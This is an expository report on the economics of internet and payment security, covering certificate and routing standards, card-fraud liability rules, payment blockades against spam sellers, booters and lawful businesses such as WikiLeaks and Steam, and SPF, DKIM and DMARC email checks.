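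Certificate authorities charged more for "extended validation" certificates, which involved checking a company's legal identity. Browsers displayed the company's name on sites that had them. Research found that users did not notice or understand the difference, and browsers removed the display. Helme counted 15,604 sites with these certificates in 2020 and 4,186 in 2026.

Some critics want certificate authorities to refuse phishing sites. Aas and colleagues, who run such an authority and would bear the cost, argue that it is badly placed to do so. It checks a site when it issues a certificate, but the content can change an hour later. It can also withdraw a certificate only for a whole domain, so acting on one malicious advertisement could take down a news site. For these reasons, Let's Encrypt stopped consulting Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates. A browser can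 check each page as it loads and block only the harmful one, so it is the better place for this check too. Fraudsters can still move to a new domain for the price of registering it.

### IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI

Certificates also depend on the DNS and internet routing, older systems that have no such enforcer. To confirm that someone controls a domain, a certificate authority looks the name up in the DNS and connects over the internet. An attacker who falsifies the DNS answer or reroutes the connection can pass this test and receive a genuine certificate for someone else's site.

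Defences exist for both. DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers so that a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can detect forged answers. RPKI uses signed records to state which network may announce which internet addresses, and other networks can check the routes they receive through BGP against these records. Both have spread far more slowly than HTTPS, as has IPv6, which adds addresses rather than security. In the table, the shares of sites come from Helme's 2026 crawl, and the other figures for IPv6 and RPKI come from Bucknall and colleagues.

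| Standard | Published | Recent uptake | What happens to those who do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | 80% of popular sites redirect to it | Chrome asks the visitor for permission first |
| IPv6 | 1998 | About half of users, 42% of popular sites | IPv4 still connects them |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | 9% of popular sites | Resolvers accept their unsigned answers |
| RPKI | 2012 | About 50% coverage | Networks accept routes that have no record |

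No one enforces the standards in the last three rows the way browsers enforce HTTPS. A network that refused every route without an RPKI record would cut its own customers off from much of the internet, and they would blame the network.

DANE, a standard published in 2012 that builds on DNSSEC, lets a site place its key in the signed DNS, which could reduce its dependence on certificate authorities. No major browser supported it, so site owners had little reason to set it up, and browser makers had little reason to add support because hardly any sites used it. Let's Encrypt, which opened in 2015, avoided this problem because IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for its certificates, so nearly every existing browser accepted them from the first day.

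## Card payments and who bears the cost of fraud, 1996 to 2026

HTTPS keeps a card number secret on its way to an online shop, but the shop can't tell whether the person who typed the number owns the card. From 1996, Visa and MasterCard backed several ways to check this. A well-designed method failed, while a much weaker one spread to hundreds of millions of accounts because shops that used it paid for less of the fraud.

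### How a card payment works

Suppose Anna buys headphones for $100 by card. Three parties take part besides Anna and the shop, which the industry calls the merchant. The issuing bank gave Anna her card. The acquiring bank handles card payments for the shop. A card network such as Visa connects the two banks and writes the rules they follow.

1. Authorization: the shop sends the card details and the amount to the acquiring bank, which passes them through the network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank approves or declines within seconds.
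2. Clearing: the shop submits its approved sales, and the network works out what the banks owe one another.
3. Settlement: the issuing bank pays the acquiring bank, which credits the shop. The banks and the network keep a fee.
4. Chargeback: if Anna reports that she never bought the headphones, the issuing bank normally refunds her. Where the network's rules make the shop liable, the issuing bank then reverses the payment, and the acquiring bank's side takes the $100 back from the shop's account. The shop can dispute this.

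The issuing bank can refuse a payment, but it depends on evidence that the merchant collects. If that evidence is bad, the card network's rules determine who pays. In the United States before 2015, issuing banks generally paid for fraud in shops, and merchants paid for fraud online or by telephone. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016) found in *Chargebacks* that merchants ended up liable for 70% to 80% of chargebacks, including those over faulty or missing goods.

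### Checking online buyers

Visa and MasterCard began with competing designs, then worked together with IBM, Microsoft, Netscape and others to write Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), whose first full version appeared in 1997. SET used a "dual signature", as Shoniregun and Zhao call it in *SET*. The customer's software computes one hash of the order and another of the payment details, combines them, and signs the result with the customer's private key. The shop gets the order and the hash of the payment details, while the bank gets the payment details and the hash of the order. Both can confirm that the customer approved this payment for this order, without the shop seeing the card number or the bank seeing what was bought.

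SET required both customers and merchants to install special software, which TechTarget's *Secure Electronic Transaction SET* considers its biggest drawback. Banks had to support it too, and few wanted to go first. Natasha David's *Get ready, SET, wait* reported that three of Australia's four big banks would not support it until consumers asked for it, while merchants said consumers would not ask until the banks supported it. Datamation's *On your mark, get SET, wait!* reported that MasterCard alone had 82 pilots in 32 countries, and that a Visa executive admitted the company's expectations had been "unrealistic". Most shops settled for ordinary encrypted connections. As Jarupunphol and Mitchell point out, these left some security problems unsolved, but every buyer's browser already supported them.

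Card security codes required much less work from buyers, shops and banks. The code is a three- or four-digit number printed on the card but not stored on its magnetic stripe. The buyer types it into one extra field, and the shop sends it with the authorization request for the issuing bank to check. This stops a thief who has copied only the stripe. But the number stays the same for the life of the card, so a fake shop can collect it with the other card details and reuse it.

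Visa introduced 3-D Secure in 2001 as Verified by Visa, which added a password to online card payments. The shop sends the card number to the network and receives the address of a password form, then displays the form inside its own page. If the buyer enters the right password, the shop receives a code to submit with the payment.

In *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010), the security researchers Murdoch and Anderson called this password check a textbook example of how not to design one. The form had no address bar, so customers could not see who was asking for their password. Its address belonged to a contractor that ran the system for many British banks, but when one of the researchers gave the address to his own bank, the bank told him it was a phishing site. Customers often chose their password in the middle of a purchase, with only a date of birth as proof of identity,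 and one bank invited customers to set a new password after two wrong guesses.

Even so, Visa's version alone had 250 million users by 2010. Merchants adopted it because the networks reduced their liability for disputed payments, and banks accepted that because they could pass the risk on to customers. The Royal Bank of Scotland's terms, for example, made customers financially responsible for every use of the password. Murdoch and Anderson contrast this with OpenID and similar login systems, which were better designed but did not compensate organizations for false logins, so few organizations relied on them.

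EMVCo, a standards company that the card networks own, published a redesigned 3-D Secure in 2016. The shop now sends the issuing bank more information, such as the delivery address and details of the buyer's device. The bank can approve a low-risk purchase without interrupting the buyer, or ask for a one-time code or a confirmation in its app. Merchants had complained that buyers abandoned purchases at the old version's password form, so fewer interruptions made the new version easier for them to accept. The new version also gives the bank much more data about its customers than SET would have.

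### The liability shift for chip cards

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code each time, so copied data does not work for the next purchase. Many countries moved to chip cards in the 2000s, often at their government's initiative. The US government did not require chips, but the card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that from 1 October 2015 they would charge the cost of counterfeit fraud in shops to whichever party had not adopted them.

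Suppose a thief copies the magnetic stripe of Anna's card and uses the copy to buy $100 headphones that cost the shop $70. Anna reports the purchase and gets her money back. Under the old rules, the issuing bank lost $100 and the shop kept its payment, including a $30 profit. Under the new rules, which Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* (2017) set out for merchants, who bears the loss depends on the equipment.

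| Anna's real card | Shop's terminal | Who pays, old rules | Who pays, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a chip | Reads only stripes | Issuing bank | Shop |
| Has a chip | Reads chips | Issuing bank | Issuing bank |
| Has only a stripe | Reads chips | Issuing bank | Issuing bank |
| Has only a stripe | Reads only stripes | Issuing bank | Issuing bank |

If Anna's card has a chip and the shop's terminal can't read it, the issuing bank takes back the $100. The shop has also lost the headphones, so it loses $70 overall and must sell more than two further pairs to recover. If the terminal can read chips, the purchase will usually fail because the terminal requires a chip and the copy doesn't have one.

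The networks made it expensive to keep an old terminal by changing a rule that already bound the banks, and through them the merchants. They did not have to persuade each merchant that chips were a good idea. Merchants also had no need to wait for others to switch, whereas a mail server operator might. If anything, each merchant that switched increased the risk of fraud for those that had not, because thieves had fewer places left to use a copied stripe.

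*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) compares the year to September 2014 with the first year under the new rules, using data from companies that processed 20% to 30% of the relevant card payments. Merchants' fraud losses on in-person Visa and MasterCard payments, excluding those made with a PIN, rose from $1.02 to $6.88 per $10,000 of sales. In that first year, merchants lost $9.24 per $10,000 on stripe payments and $0.02 per $10,000 on chip payments. The overall rate of fraud on stripe payments had not risen, so most of the increase in merchants' losses came from the change in who paid for fraud.

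The table shows how strong this pressure was for different businesses. The third column is calculated from the loss rates and assumes a terminal that costs $500 and removes all the merchant's losses.

| Type of merchant | Fraud loss per $10,000 of stripe sales | Stripe sales at which a $500 terminal pays for itself | Chip share of in-person sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department and clothing stores | $25.43 | $197,000 | 32% |
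| Grocery and drug stores | $12.56 | $398,000 | 46% |
| Travel | $8.96 | $558,000 | 18% |
| Restaurants | $2.99 | $1.67 million | 13% |

Businesses that lost more had generally switched faster. Losses also rose at gas stations, from $1.31 to $5.29 per $10,000, although their liability had not yet changed because the networks had given them a later deadline. Hayashi and colleagues take this as a sign that thieves were exploiting magnetic stripes more heavily while they still could.

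The shift also penalized merchants who had tried to comply. A new terminal needed certification before it could process chips, and many small and mid-sized merchants who were still waiting for it when the rule took effect were still liable. Visa gave some relief, for instance by barring chargebacks, from July 2016, for counterfeit purchases under $25.

### What happened to fraud

Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) reported that counterfeit fraud fell 80% between September 2015 and September 2018 at merchants that had upgraded to chip terminals. Across all merchants it fell 48%, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. The 80% figure overstates the effect of chips on fraud as a whole, since thieves could still use counterfeit cards at shops without chip terminals.

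Later data on debit cards are less encouraging. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) puts counterfeit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard at $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person debit payments in 2015. The rate fell to $6.60 in 2017 but rose to $9.10 by 2021. A 2026 update from the Kansas City Fed puts it at $8.00 in 2023. In France and Australia, the rate in 2021 was about $0.10.

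One likely reason is that American cards and terminals still support stripes. A thief can deliberately damage the chip on a counterfeit card so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. Most US credit cards also never required a PIN, and the networks stopped requiring a signature in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on the same networks almost tripled between 2015 and 2021.

Meanwhile thieves turned to online shops, where the chips in cards gave no protection. In Britain, online, telephone and mail-order fraud had already risen 118% between 2003 and 2008, as chip cards spread, and had come to make up more than half of all card fraud. In the United States, Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to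 $4.57 billion. The total rose by about $400 million. Online shopping was growing too, but the fraud rate on remote payments also rose.

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* report, which covers debit cards from larger US banks, shows who has paid for fraud since then. Total fraud losses rose from $7.80 per $10,000 of spending in 2011 to $17.60 in 2023. Multiplying these totals by each party's share gives the following losses for each party.

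| Who bore the loss | Share, 2011 | Share, 2023 | Per $10,000, 2011 | Per $10,000, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing banks | 59.8% | 28.3% | $4.66 | $4.98 |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | $2.99 | $8.78 |
| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% | Under $0.14 | $3.84 |

Banks' losses grew in line with spending, and merchants and cardholders bore nearly all the increase beyond that. Merchants' share grew largely because of online shopping, where they had been liable all along. The increase in cardholders' share is harder to explain, because neither the law nor the network rules had changed for them by 2021. Hayashi suggests that customers may be reporting fraud later, or that banks may have become stricter about refunds, but has no data to distinguish between these explanations.

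### Security rules by contract

Many of the card numbers used in online fraud are stolen in break-ins at merchants, and other companies often bear the losses. The card networks responded with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, usually called PCI, first published in 2004. It requires merchants to encrypt card numbers they send over public networks, restrict which staff can see them, and delete security codes after authorization.

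A council that the networks founded in 2006 maintains the standard but does not enforce it. Each network requires acquiring banks to make their merchants comply, and the banks write that duty into their merchant contracts. If a merchant fails to comply, the network can fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. The largest merchants need an outside assessor, while most small ones assess themselves by questionnaire, so evidence of compliance is weakest for the merchants with the fewest security staff.

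Nevada and a few other US states have written parts of the standard into law. Elsewhere, a merchant that ignores it generally breaks only a contract. That contract still strongly constrains merchants, because they can avoid the rules only by giving up card payments, and a merchant's bank can end the contract if the merchant breaks them. The card networks also used this sanction against merchants that advertised through spam.

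### Strong authentication by law in Europe

Murdoch and Anderson argued in 2010 that regulators should step in for customers, and that a bank should ask its customer to approve a particular amount to a particular merchant. European law now requires something close to this. Under the second Payment Services Directive, banks must apply strong customer authentication to many electronic payments, which means checking two of three things about the customer, namely something they know (such as a password), have (such as a phone) or are (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, the resulting code must be valid only for the specific amount and payee. The directive also says that customers whose bank did not ask for strong authentication do not pay for the fraud unless they took part in it. A merchant or acquiring bank that fails to accept strong authentication must compensate the customer's bank.

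The rule gave European merchants a reason to adopt the new 3-D Secure, whatever they thought of its effect on sales. The EBA (2025), the EU's banking regulator, dates the requirement to 2020 and credits it with helping to reduce fraud.

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found lower fraud rates on card payments with strong authentication than on those without. In 2024, fraud took €3.30 of every €10,000 spent on European cards, with rates of €9.10 for remote payments and €0.70 for in-person ones. Fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the payee was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication, than on domestic payments. Part of that gap probably reflects the greater risk of distant sellers. American rates are higher for both remote and in-person payments. In 2023, in-person debit fraud on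 networks like Visa's was $14.20 per $10,000, and remote fraud was above $19.20.

The comparison is less clear for bank transfers. Payments Industry Intelligence's *A deep dive into payment fraud in the EU* gave a fraud rate of 0.001% for transfers with strong authentication in the first half of 2023, and rates three to five times higher for some transfers without it. But the 2025 report found more fraud on authenticated transfers, probably because banks require strong authentication for riskier transfers.

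Only 40% of European card payments by number went through strong authentication in 2024, mainly because small contactless payments are exempt. The check is also designed for a customer who is there to approve each purchase, which makes it awkward when an AI agent does the buying. It can't help a customer who has been tricked into approving the payment. Such deception accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of all losses from transfer fraud in 2024, against 38% for cards, so banks have less financial reason to refuse a suspicious transfer than a suspicious card payment.

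## Card networks cut off spam merchants, 2010 to 2026

Blocklists and filters had made spam harder to deliver, but spammers still made money from it. Around 2010 a group of researchers, mostly at two University of California campuses, began to study whether banks and card networks could stop the sellers behind it.

### Which banks took the payments

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the business behind spam from the link in a message to the delivery of the goods. Between August and October 2010 they collected about 969 million web addresses advertised in spam, some from anti-spam companies and some from infected computers they ran. Fewer than a tenth of the addresses were distinct. The team's software tried to visit nearly 15 million of them, and the domains it covered accounted for 98% of all the addresses collected.

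The researchers then picked out sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. The sites accounted for 365 million of the addresses and 69,002 domains, but they belonged to only 45 sales organizations, known as affiliate programs. Spammers advertise for a program and earn a commission of 30% to 50% on each sale. The program usually designs the shop, takes the payment and arranges delivery, so thousands of websites can depend on one program's bank.

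To identify the banks, the team placed 120 orders. Each used its own prepaid Visa card and an internet address near the delivery address, so that the shops' fraud checks would not reject it. Banks authorized 76 of the orders and completed payment on 56, and 49 products arrived. The company that issued the cards gave the researchers its transaction records, which identified each seller's acquiring bank. The researchers bought only non-prescription products and software they already had a licence for.

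Levchenko and colleagues counted 13 acquiring banks, although their list names 14. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Azerigazbank, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%. These shares are based on how much spam advertised each program, because the researchers could not see sales. The researchers also assumed that all of a program's sites used the same bank, which their test orders contradicted in only two cases.

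Domain registration was concentrated too. NauNet, a Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names), had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains. But sellers could replace a domain far more easily than they could replace a bank.

| What the seller loses | Alternatives | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 registrars | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web server | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked machines | $5 to $200 per thousand hijacked machines |
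| Merchant account | The few banks willing to take risky sellers | Days or weeks of delay, set-up fees and possibly the money held by the old bank |

The last of these costs can be large. Banks often hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller that takes $10,000 a day and has 10% held back for 180 days would have $180,000 held at its bank, which it may forfeit if the bank closes the account. Ten days without card payments would cost it another $100,000 in sales.

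The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programs still used the same bank. Others had switched, but the researchers found only one bank they had not seen before, so the supply of willing banks seemed small.

Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse their cardholders' remote purchases of certain types of goods when the seller's bank was on a list of banks that served spam merchants. A modest number of test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts. American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way. The researchers thought that pressing the sellers' own banks would probably be too slow, but brand owners and card networks soon tried this.

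### How a complaint closed an account

The card networks had no clear legal duty to act. In 2007 a US appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a case against Visa and MasterCard over payments to websites that sold stolen photographs. In 2011 White House officials pressed payment companies to help protect copyrights and trademarks, and five of them adopted "best practices". Visa also tightened its rules that June. It classed online pharmacies as high-risk, required banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital, and raised its fines.

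McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe how a company could use these rules against a website selling copies of its product:

1. The company, or someone working for it, places a test order on the site.
2. The card network finds the seller's acquiring bank from the record of that payment.
3. The network tells the bank to deal with the seller, and can fine it if it does not. Fines rise with repeated violations.
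4. The bank usually closes the account, and may keep the money it has held back.

A test order is more precise evidence than the network addresses on a spam blocklist because it links a particular website to a particular merchant account. Each order cost a few tens of dollars, and the acquiring bank had a reason to respond because the fine fell on the bank.

An industry group, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, turned the procedure into a permanent service called RogueBlock in January 2012. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) describes how it works. Brand owners pay $6,000 a year, plus $3,900 for setup and maintenance, and can submit up to 25 complaints a month through a website. The coalition can then place an order with a valid card that is set to decline, which identifies the merchant account without anyone buying a counterfeit. In 2013 the coalition reported that it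 had identified 26,000 payment channels on 7,500 accused websites and closed more than 2,100 merchant accounts. Those figures don't show how many sellers reopened elsewhere.

### What happened next

Over more than two years, McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programs and 15 counterfeit-software programs, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints by brand owners. Whenever a merchant account dropped out of use, they checked what happened to the next order placed with the same program.

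| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) | Complaint, pharmacies (32) | Complaint, software (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) | 3 (9%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) | 25 (78%) | 8 (50%) |
| Did not succeed, and none did later | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) | 4 (13%) | 6 (38%) |

After a complaint, sellers were much more likely to have to change banks but hardly more likely to lose card payments altogether. Ten of the 48 accounts ended that way, compared with about nine if 18% had done so without any complaint. The higher rate for software is based on six accounts.

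This was also not a controlled experiment, because brand owners chose whom to complain about. The researchers often could not tell why the other 185 accounts had closed. One Latvian bank that served several software programs collapsed in November 2011 for unrelated reasons, just as the main wave of software complaints began. Some orders may also have failed because the seller recognized a test buyer. The timing of the closures is better evidence that complaints worked, because in all but a handful of cases the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

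### Why counterfeit software collapsed and pharmacies survived

The software complaints came from one large manufacturer, which targeted every counterfeit-software program and pursued each new account a program opened. A bank or payment broker that took on such a client could therefore expect trouble within weeks. In late November 2011, one program told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for this software). A week later someone posted that all the programs had closed.

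Two had survived by removing the complaining manufacturer's products and selling other companies' software. Only a brand's owner could complain about copies of its products, and the other owners had not organized a campaign.

Pharmacies were a larger and more profitable business, and the complaints against them were less comprehensive. Some avoided trademark complaints by selling generics instead of branded pills, such as sildenafil citrate instead of Viagra, although they risked losing customers who did not know the generic name. Legal differences between countries also helped them. Levchenko and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether selling these products was illegal where some of the banks were based.

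Sellers also tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen pharmacy programs phoned customers to confirm orders, usually first orders. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence, a card statement or a prescription. Some refused cards from particular issuers, so McCoy and colleagues had to get cards from several companies. A few accepted only existing customers, although repeat orders made up only about 30% of sales at one pharmacy business the researchers had studied earlier.

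These defences drove away genuine buyers. After one program began requiring photo identification, an advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were completed. A complaint could therefore reduce sales even if it didn't close an account. But the defences also made test purchases slower and more expensive, and a small brand owner might not have the staff to invent a convincing customer for each order.

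Pharmacies also began to disguise their payments. Every card payment carries a code for the type of merchant, which the buyer's bank can use to decide whether to approve the payment. In 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments in the study had the correct code. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes as high-risk, sellers increasingly posed as grocers or cosmetics shops, and in the last two months of the study nearly 70% of the codes were wrong. One software seller put its payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. These tricks would have weakened the blocking list that Levchenko and colleagues had proposed, which relied partly on the codes. But they were riskier for sellers, because banks closed such accounts quickly once they found out, without needing a complaint from a brand owner.

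### Cutting off attacks for hire

A "booter" is a service that, for a fee, floods a website with traffic until it goes offline. In 2014 most booters took payment through PayPal, which deals with merchants directly and so could refuse them without going through another bank.

*Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes an experiment run with PayPal's help. Researchers monitored 23 booters for about six weeks, then began reporting their accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them. The average life of an account fell from just over a week to about three days. Booters were unable to take PayPal payments 63% of the time, up from 20%, and seven closed. Others switched accounts more often, sent customers through intermediary websites to hide where the customers came from, or asked them to arrange payment by message. The researchers had to keep watching for new accounts.

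Most of the survivors added Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send one another without a bank or card network. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analyzes the leaked database of vDOS, a booter that earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a news site on computer crime, reported the main results. The service's monthly revenue peaked at over $42,000 just before the intervention and fell to just over $20,000 by the last full month in the data. By August 2015 its PayPal income had dropped by $12,458 a month, and Bitcoin had replaced about half of that, $6,360. vDOS also tried other companies that accept cards, but its income from them fell from $18,167 in September 2015 to $1,700 the following June.

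Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that users who had paid through regulated companies were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Karami, Park and McCoy reported that another booter, which accepted only Bitcoin, turned just 2% of the people who signed up into paying customers. Buyers had a choice and seem to have found Bitcoin too much trouble.

The number of attacks launched through vDOS fell by about 40%, from nearly 100,000 a month to under 60,000. The attack data are incomplete, and it is impossible to tell from one service's database whether its former customers went to a competitor. In December 2018 an international police operation took down 15 of the largest booters, but the volume of attacks recovered within weeks. Seizing websites may have a less lasting effect than cutting off payments, but nobody has tested the two side by side.

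### When the refused party has broken no law

The features that make a bank account hard for counterfeiters to replace also make it hard for everyone else. WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, lost several payment services in 2010 after it released secret US military and diplomatic files. The payment company Moneybookers closed its account in August, and PayPal, Visa and MasterCard cut it off in December. Its founder, Julian Assange, said the blockade cost it 95% of its revenue.

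No court had ordered the blockade or found WikiLeaks guilty of a crime. Moneybookers cited the site's presence on a US government watchlist, while Visa and MasterCard declined to explain their decisions to *Forbes*. According to Bridy, documents that WikiLeaks later published showed that congressional staff had directly pressed the two networks. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor, the local company that had handled card donations to the site, to resume handling them, but by then the blockade had lasted more than two years.

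Delay also decided the outcome for AllofMP3.com, a Russian music shop that sold songs for a small fraction of the usual price. American record companies considered it a pirate site, but a Russian court found that its operator was acting legally because he paid royalties to a Russian collecting society. Visa and MasterCard stopped serving the shop in 2006 at the record industry's request. The shop won its case in Russia over the Visa payments, but by then Russia had changed its law and the shop had closed. The networks have since narrowed such blocks. If a product is legal in the seller's country but illegal in the buyer's, MasterCard's policy is to stop only payments from countries where the sale is illegal.

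Bridy mainly criticized the 2011 agreement for how it treats accused merchants. The merchant must produce "credible evidence" of innocence, whereas in court the accuser would have to prove the infringement. The payment company or the merchant's bank then acts as investigator and judge, and the only appeal is to the payment company. Even if that company thinks the merchant is probably innocent, it can cut the merchant off if the brand owner agrees to cover the company's legal costs. The company therefore has little reason to side with the merchant, especially since large brand owners are valuable customers. Bridy recommended a right of appeal to a neutral third party.

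By October 2012 no merchant had disputed a complaint made through RogueBlock. The complaints may have been accurate, which is plausible for sites selling obvious fakes, or accused merchants may have found it easier to open a new account than to argue. The evidence for a complaint is weaker when a site sells both legal and illegal products, because one test order shows little about the rest of its stock. Other refusals have not depended on counterfeit complaints. Techdirt's *PayPal Continues To Drive People To Bitcoin And Other Solutions* (2016) criticized PayPal for cutting off VPN services, which hide a user's location and browsing from others on the network and have many lawful uses.

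### Backpage, Steam and the present law

Backpage was an American website for classified advertisements, including adult ones. In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and MasterCard urging them to stop serving it, arguing that its advertisements supported sex trafficking. Both companies stopped within days. Backpage sued the sheriff, and in November a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in *Backpage.com v. Dart*. The court held that an official may criticize a company's business, but may not use threats of legal trouble to make others suppress speech that the official could not ban directly. It gave little weight to Visa's statement that it did not feel threatened, because a large company would be unlikely to admit that it was afraid of a sheriff.

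The ruling restrained the sheriff but did not require Visa or MasterCard to resume serving Backpage. The court did not need to decide whether every advertisement was legal, because a sheriff who believed some were illegal could have gone to court. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution.

Responsibility for restrictions on adult video games in 2025 was harder to trace. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop processing payments for games that depicted rape and incest. In July Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, removed many adult titles and added a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Itch.io, a smaller shop used by independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed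 them, including many that the campaign had not targeted.

Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on any gaming site, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Visa said that it did not make moral judgments about legal purchases. But Valve, which owns Steam, said that Mastercard had dealt with the payment processors and their banks and had not spoken to Valve, despite being asked to. According to Valve, the processors then rejected its policy of selling any legal game, citing a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand.

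Both accounts could be true. The network writes a broad rule and can fine the bank, the bank or processor interprets the rule cautiously, and the shop removes more than anyone specifically asked it to. The same chain of contracts let the networks close counterfeiters' accounts without dealing with them directly, and it leaves a game developer with no identifiable decision to appeal. Unlike a trademark complaint, a brand rule doesn't require anyone to show that a sale was illegal.

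In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But the First Amendment does not prevent a private network from refusing a lawful business on its own initiative. A merchant can still sue for breach of contract, although the contract usually gives the bank wide discretion to end it.

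The government has since begun to press the companies not to turn customers away. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order, directed mainly at banks and their regulators, against denying people financial services because of their beliefs or lawful business activities. In March 2026 the FTC sent letters to PayPal, Mastercard and others warning against denying customers access to goods and services, according to *Directeur FTC keurt blokkade voor de aanschaf van bepaalde games af* (Beckers, 2026), an article on a Dutch-language gaming site. According to the article's headline, the agency's head disapproved of blocking purchases of certain games. The letters do not by themselves give a rejected merchant a right to an account.

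## Large mailbox providers make sender checks compulsory, 2004 to 2026

Engineers kept developing sender checks after the working group closed in 2004. The IETF published SPF in 2006, and DKIM, a method of signing messages, came soon after. DMARC, which ties both to the address a reader sees, followed in 2012. For years domain owners could choose whether to publish the records these checks need, and mailbox providers, the companies that run people's inboxes, could choose whether to act on them. In 2024 Gmail and Yahoo began to refuse bulk mail from domains without these records.

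### A genuine and a forged message

Suppose bank.example sends Anna a notice, and a fraudster sends her an imitation. Both messages show alerts@bank.example in the From line. The fraudster owns fraud.example and has correctly set up SPF and DKIM for it. Anna's mail server applies three checks.

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework), one of the designs that the working group had debated, covers the sending machine. The bank's record in the DNS might read `v=spf1 ip4:198.51.100.0/28 -all`, which authorizes a block of 16 network addresses and marks all others as unauthorized. Anna's server checks the connecting machine against the record for the domain in the envelope sender.
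2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) covers the message. The bank's server signs it with a private key and names the signing domain. Anna's server fetches the matching public key from the DNS and verifies the signature, which fails if anyone has changed the signed parts on the way.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) covers the From line. Anna's server compares the domain there with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM. At least one must match, which engineers call alignment. By default two names match if they belong to the same organization's domain, as mail.bank.example and bank.example do. Under the strict setting they must be identical.

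| | Genuine message | Forged message |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting address | 198.51.100.5 | 203.0.113.7 |
| SPF | Passes for bank.example | Passes for fraud.example |
| DKIM | Passes for mail.bank.example | Passes for fraud.example |
| Domain in the From line | bank.example | bank.example |
| Alignment | Both match | Neither matches |
| DMARC | Passes | Fails |

The forged message passes SPF and DKIM because anyone may authorize machines and keys for a domain they own, so only the alignment check detects it. If the fraudster had put bank.example in the envelope, SPF would have failed because 203.0.113.7 is not on the bank's list.

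What happens to the forged message depends partly on the DMARC record that the bank publishes under the name _dmarc.bank.example:

`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example`

The bank can choose among three policies. With *none*, it expresses no preference about messages that fail. With *quarantine*, it tells receivers that such messages are suspicious, and each provider decides how to handle them, perhaps with the spam folder or a warning (*Forward Pass*, 2023). With *reject*, it asks receivers to refuse the message, so Anna's server can answer with code 550 and she never sees it. All three are requests, and the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), leaves the final decision to the receiver.

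The last part of the record gives an address for aggregate reports. Participating receivers send the bank a summary, usually daily, of which machines sent mail in its name and whether that mail passed. One report might list 40,000 messages from the bank's own servers that passed, 3,000 from a survey company it hired that failed, and 900 from an unknown machine. If the bank moved straight to *reject*, it would block its own surveys. It must first get the survey company to sign its mail with the bank's domain, and Herr and Levine warn that finding and fixing every such sender may take many months.

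SPF records often allow too many addresses to be good evidence of who sent a message. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, scanned 12.8 million domains in 2023 and found that 56.5% published SPF, but 34.7% allowed mail from more than 100,000 network addresses. A fraudster who can send from one of those addresses can pass SPF in the domain's name. The researchers emailed 111,951 operators about faulty records, and two weeks later the operators had corrected 3.3% of the entries.

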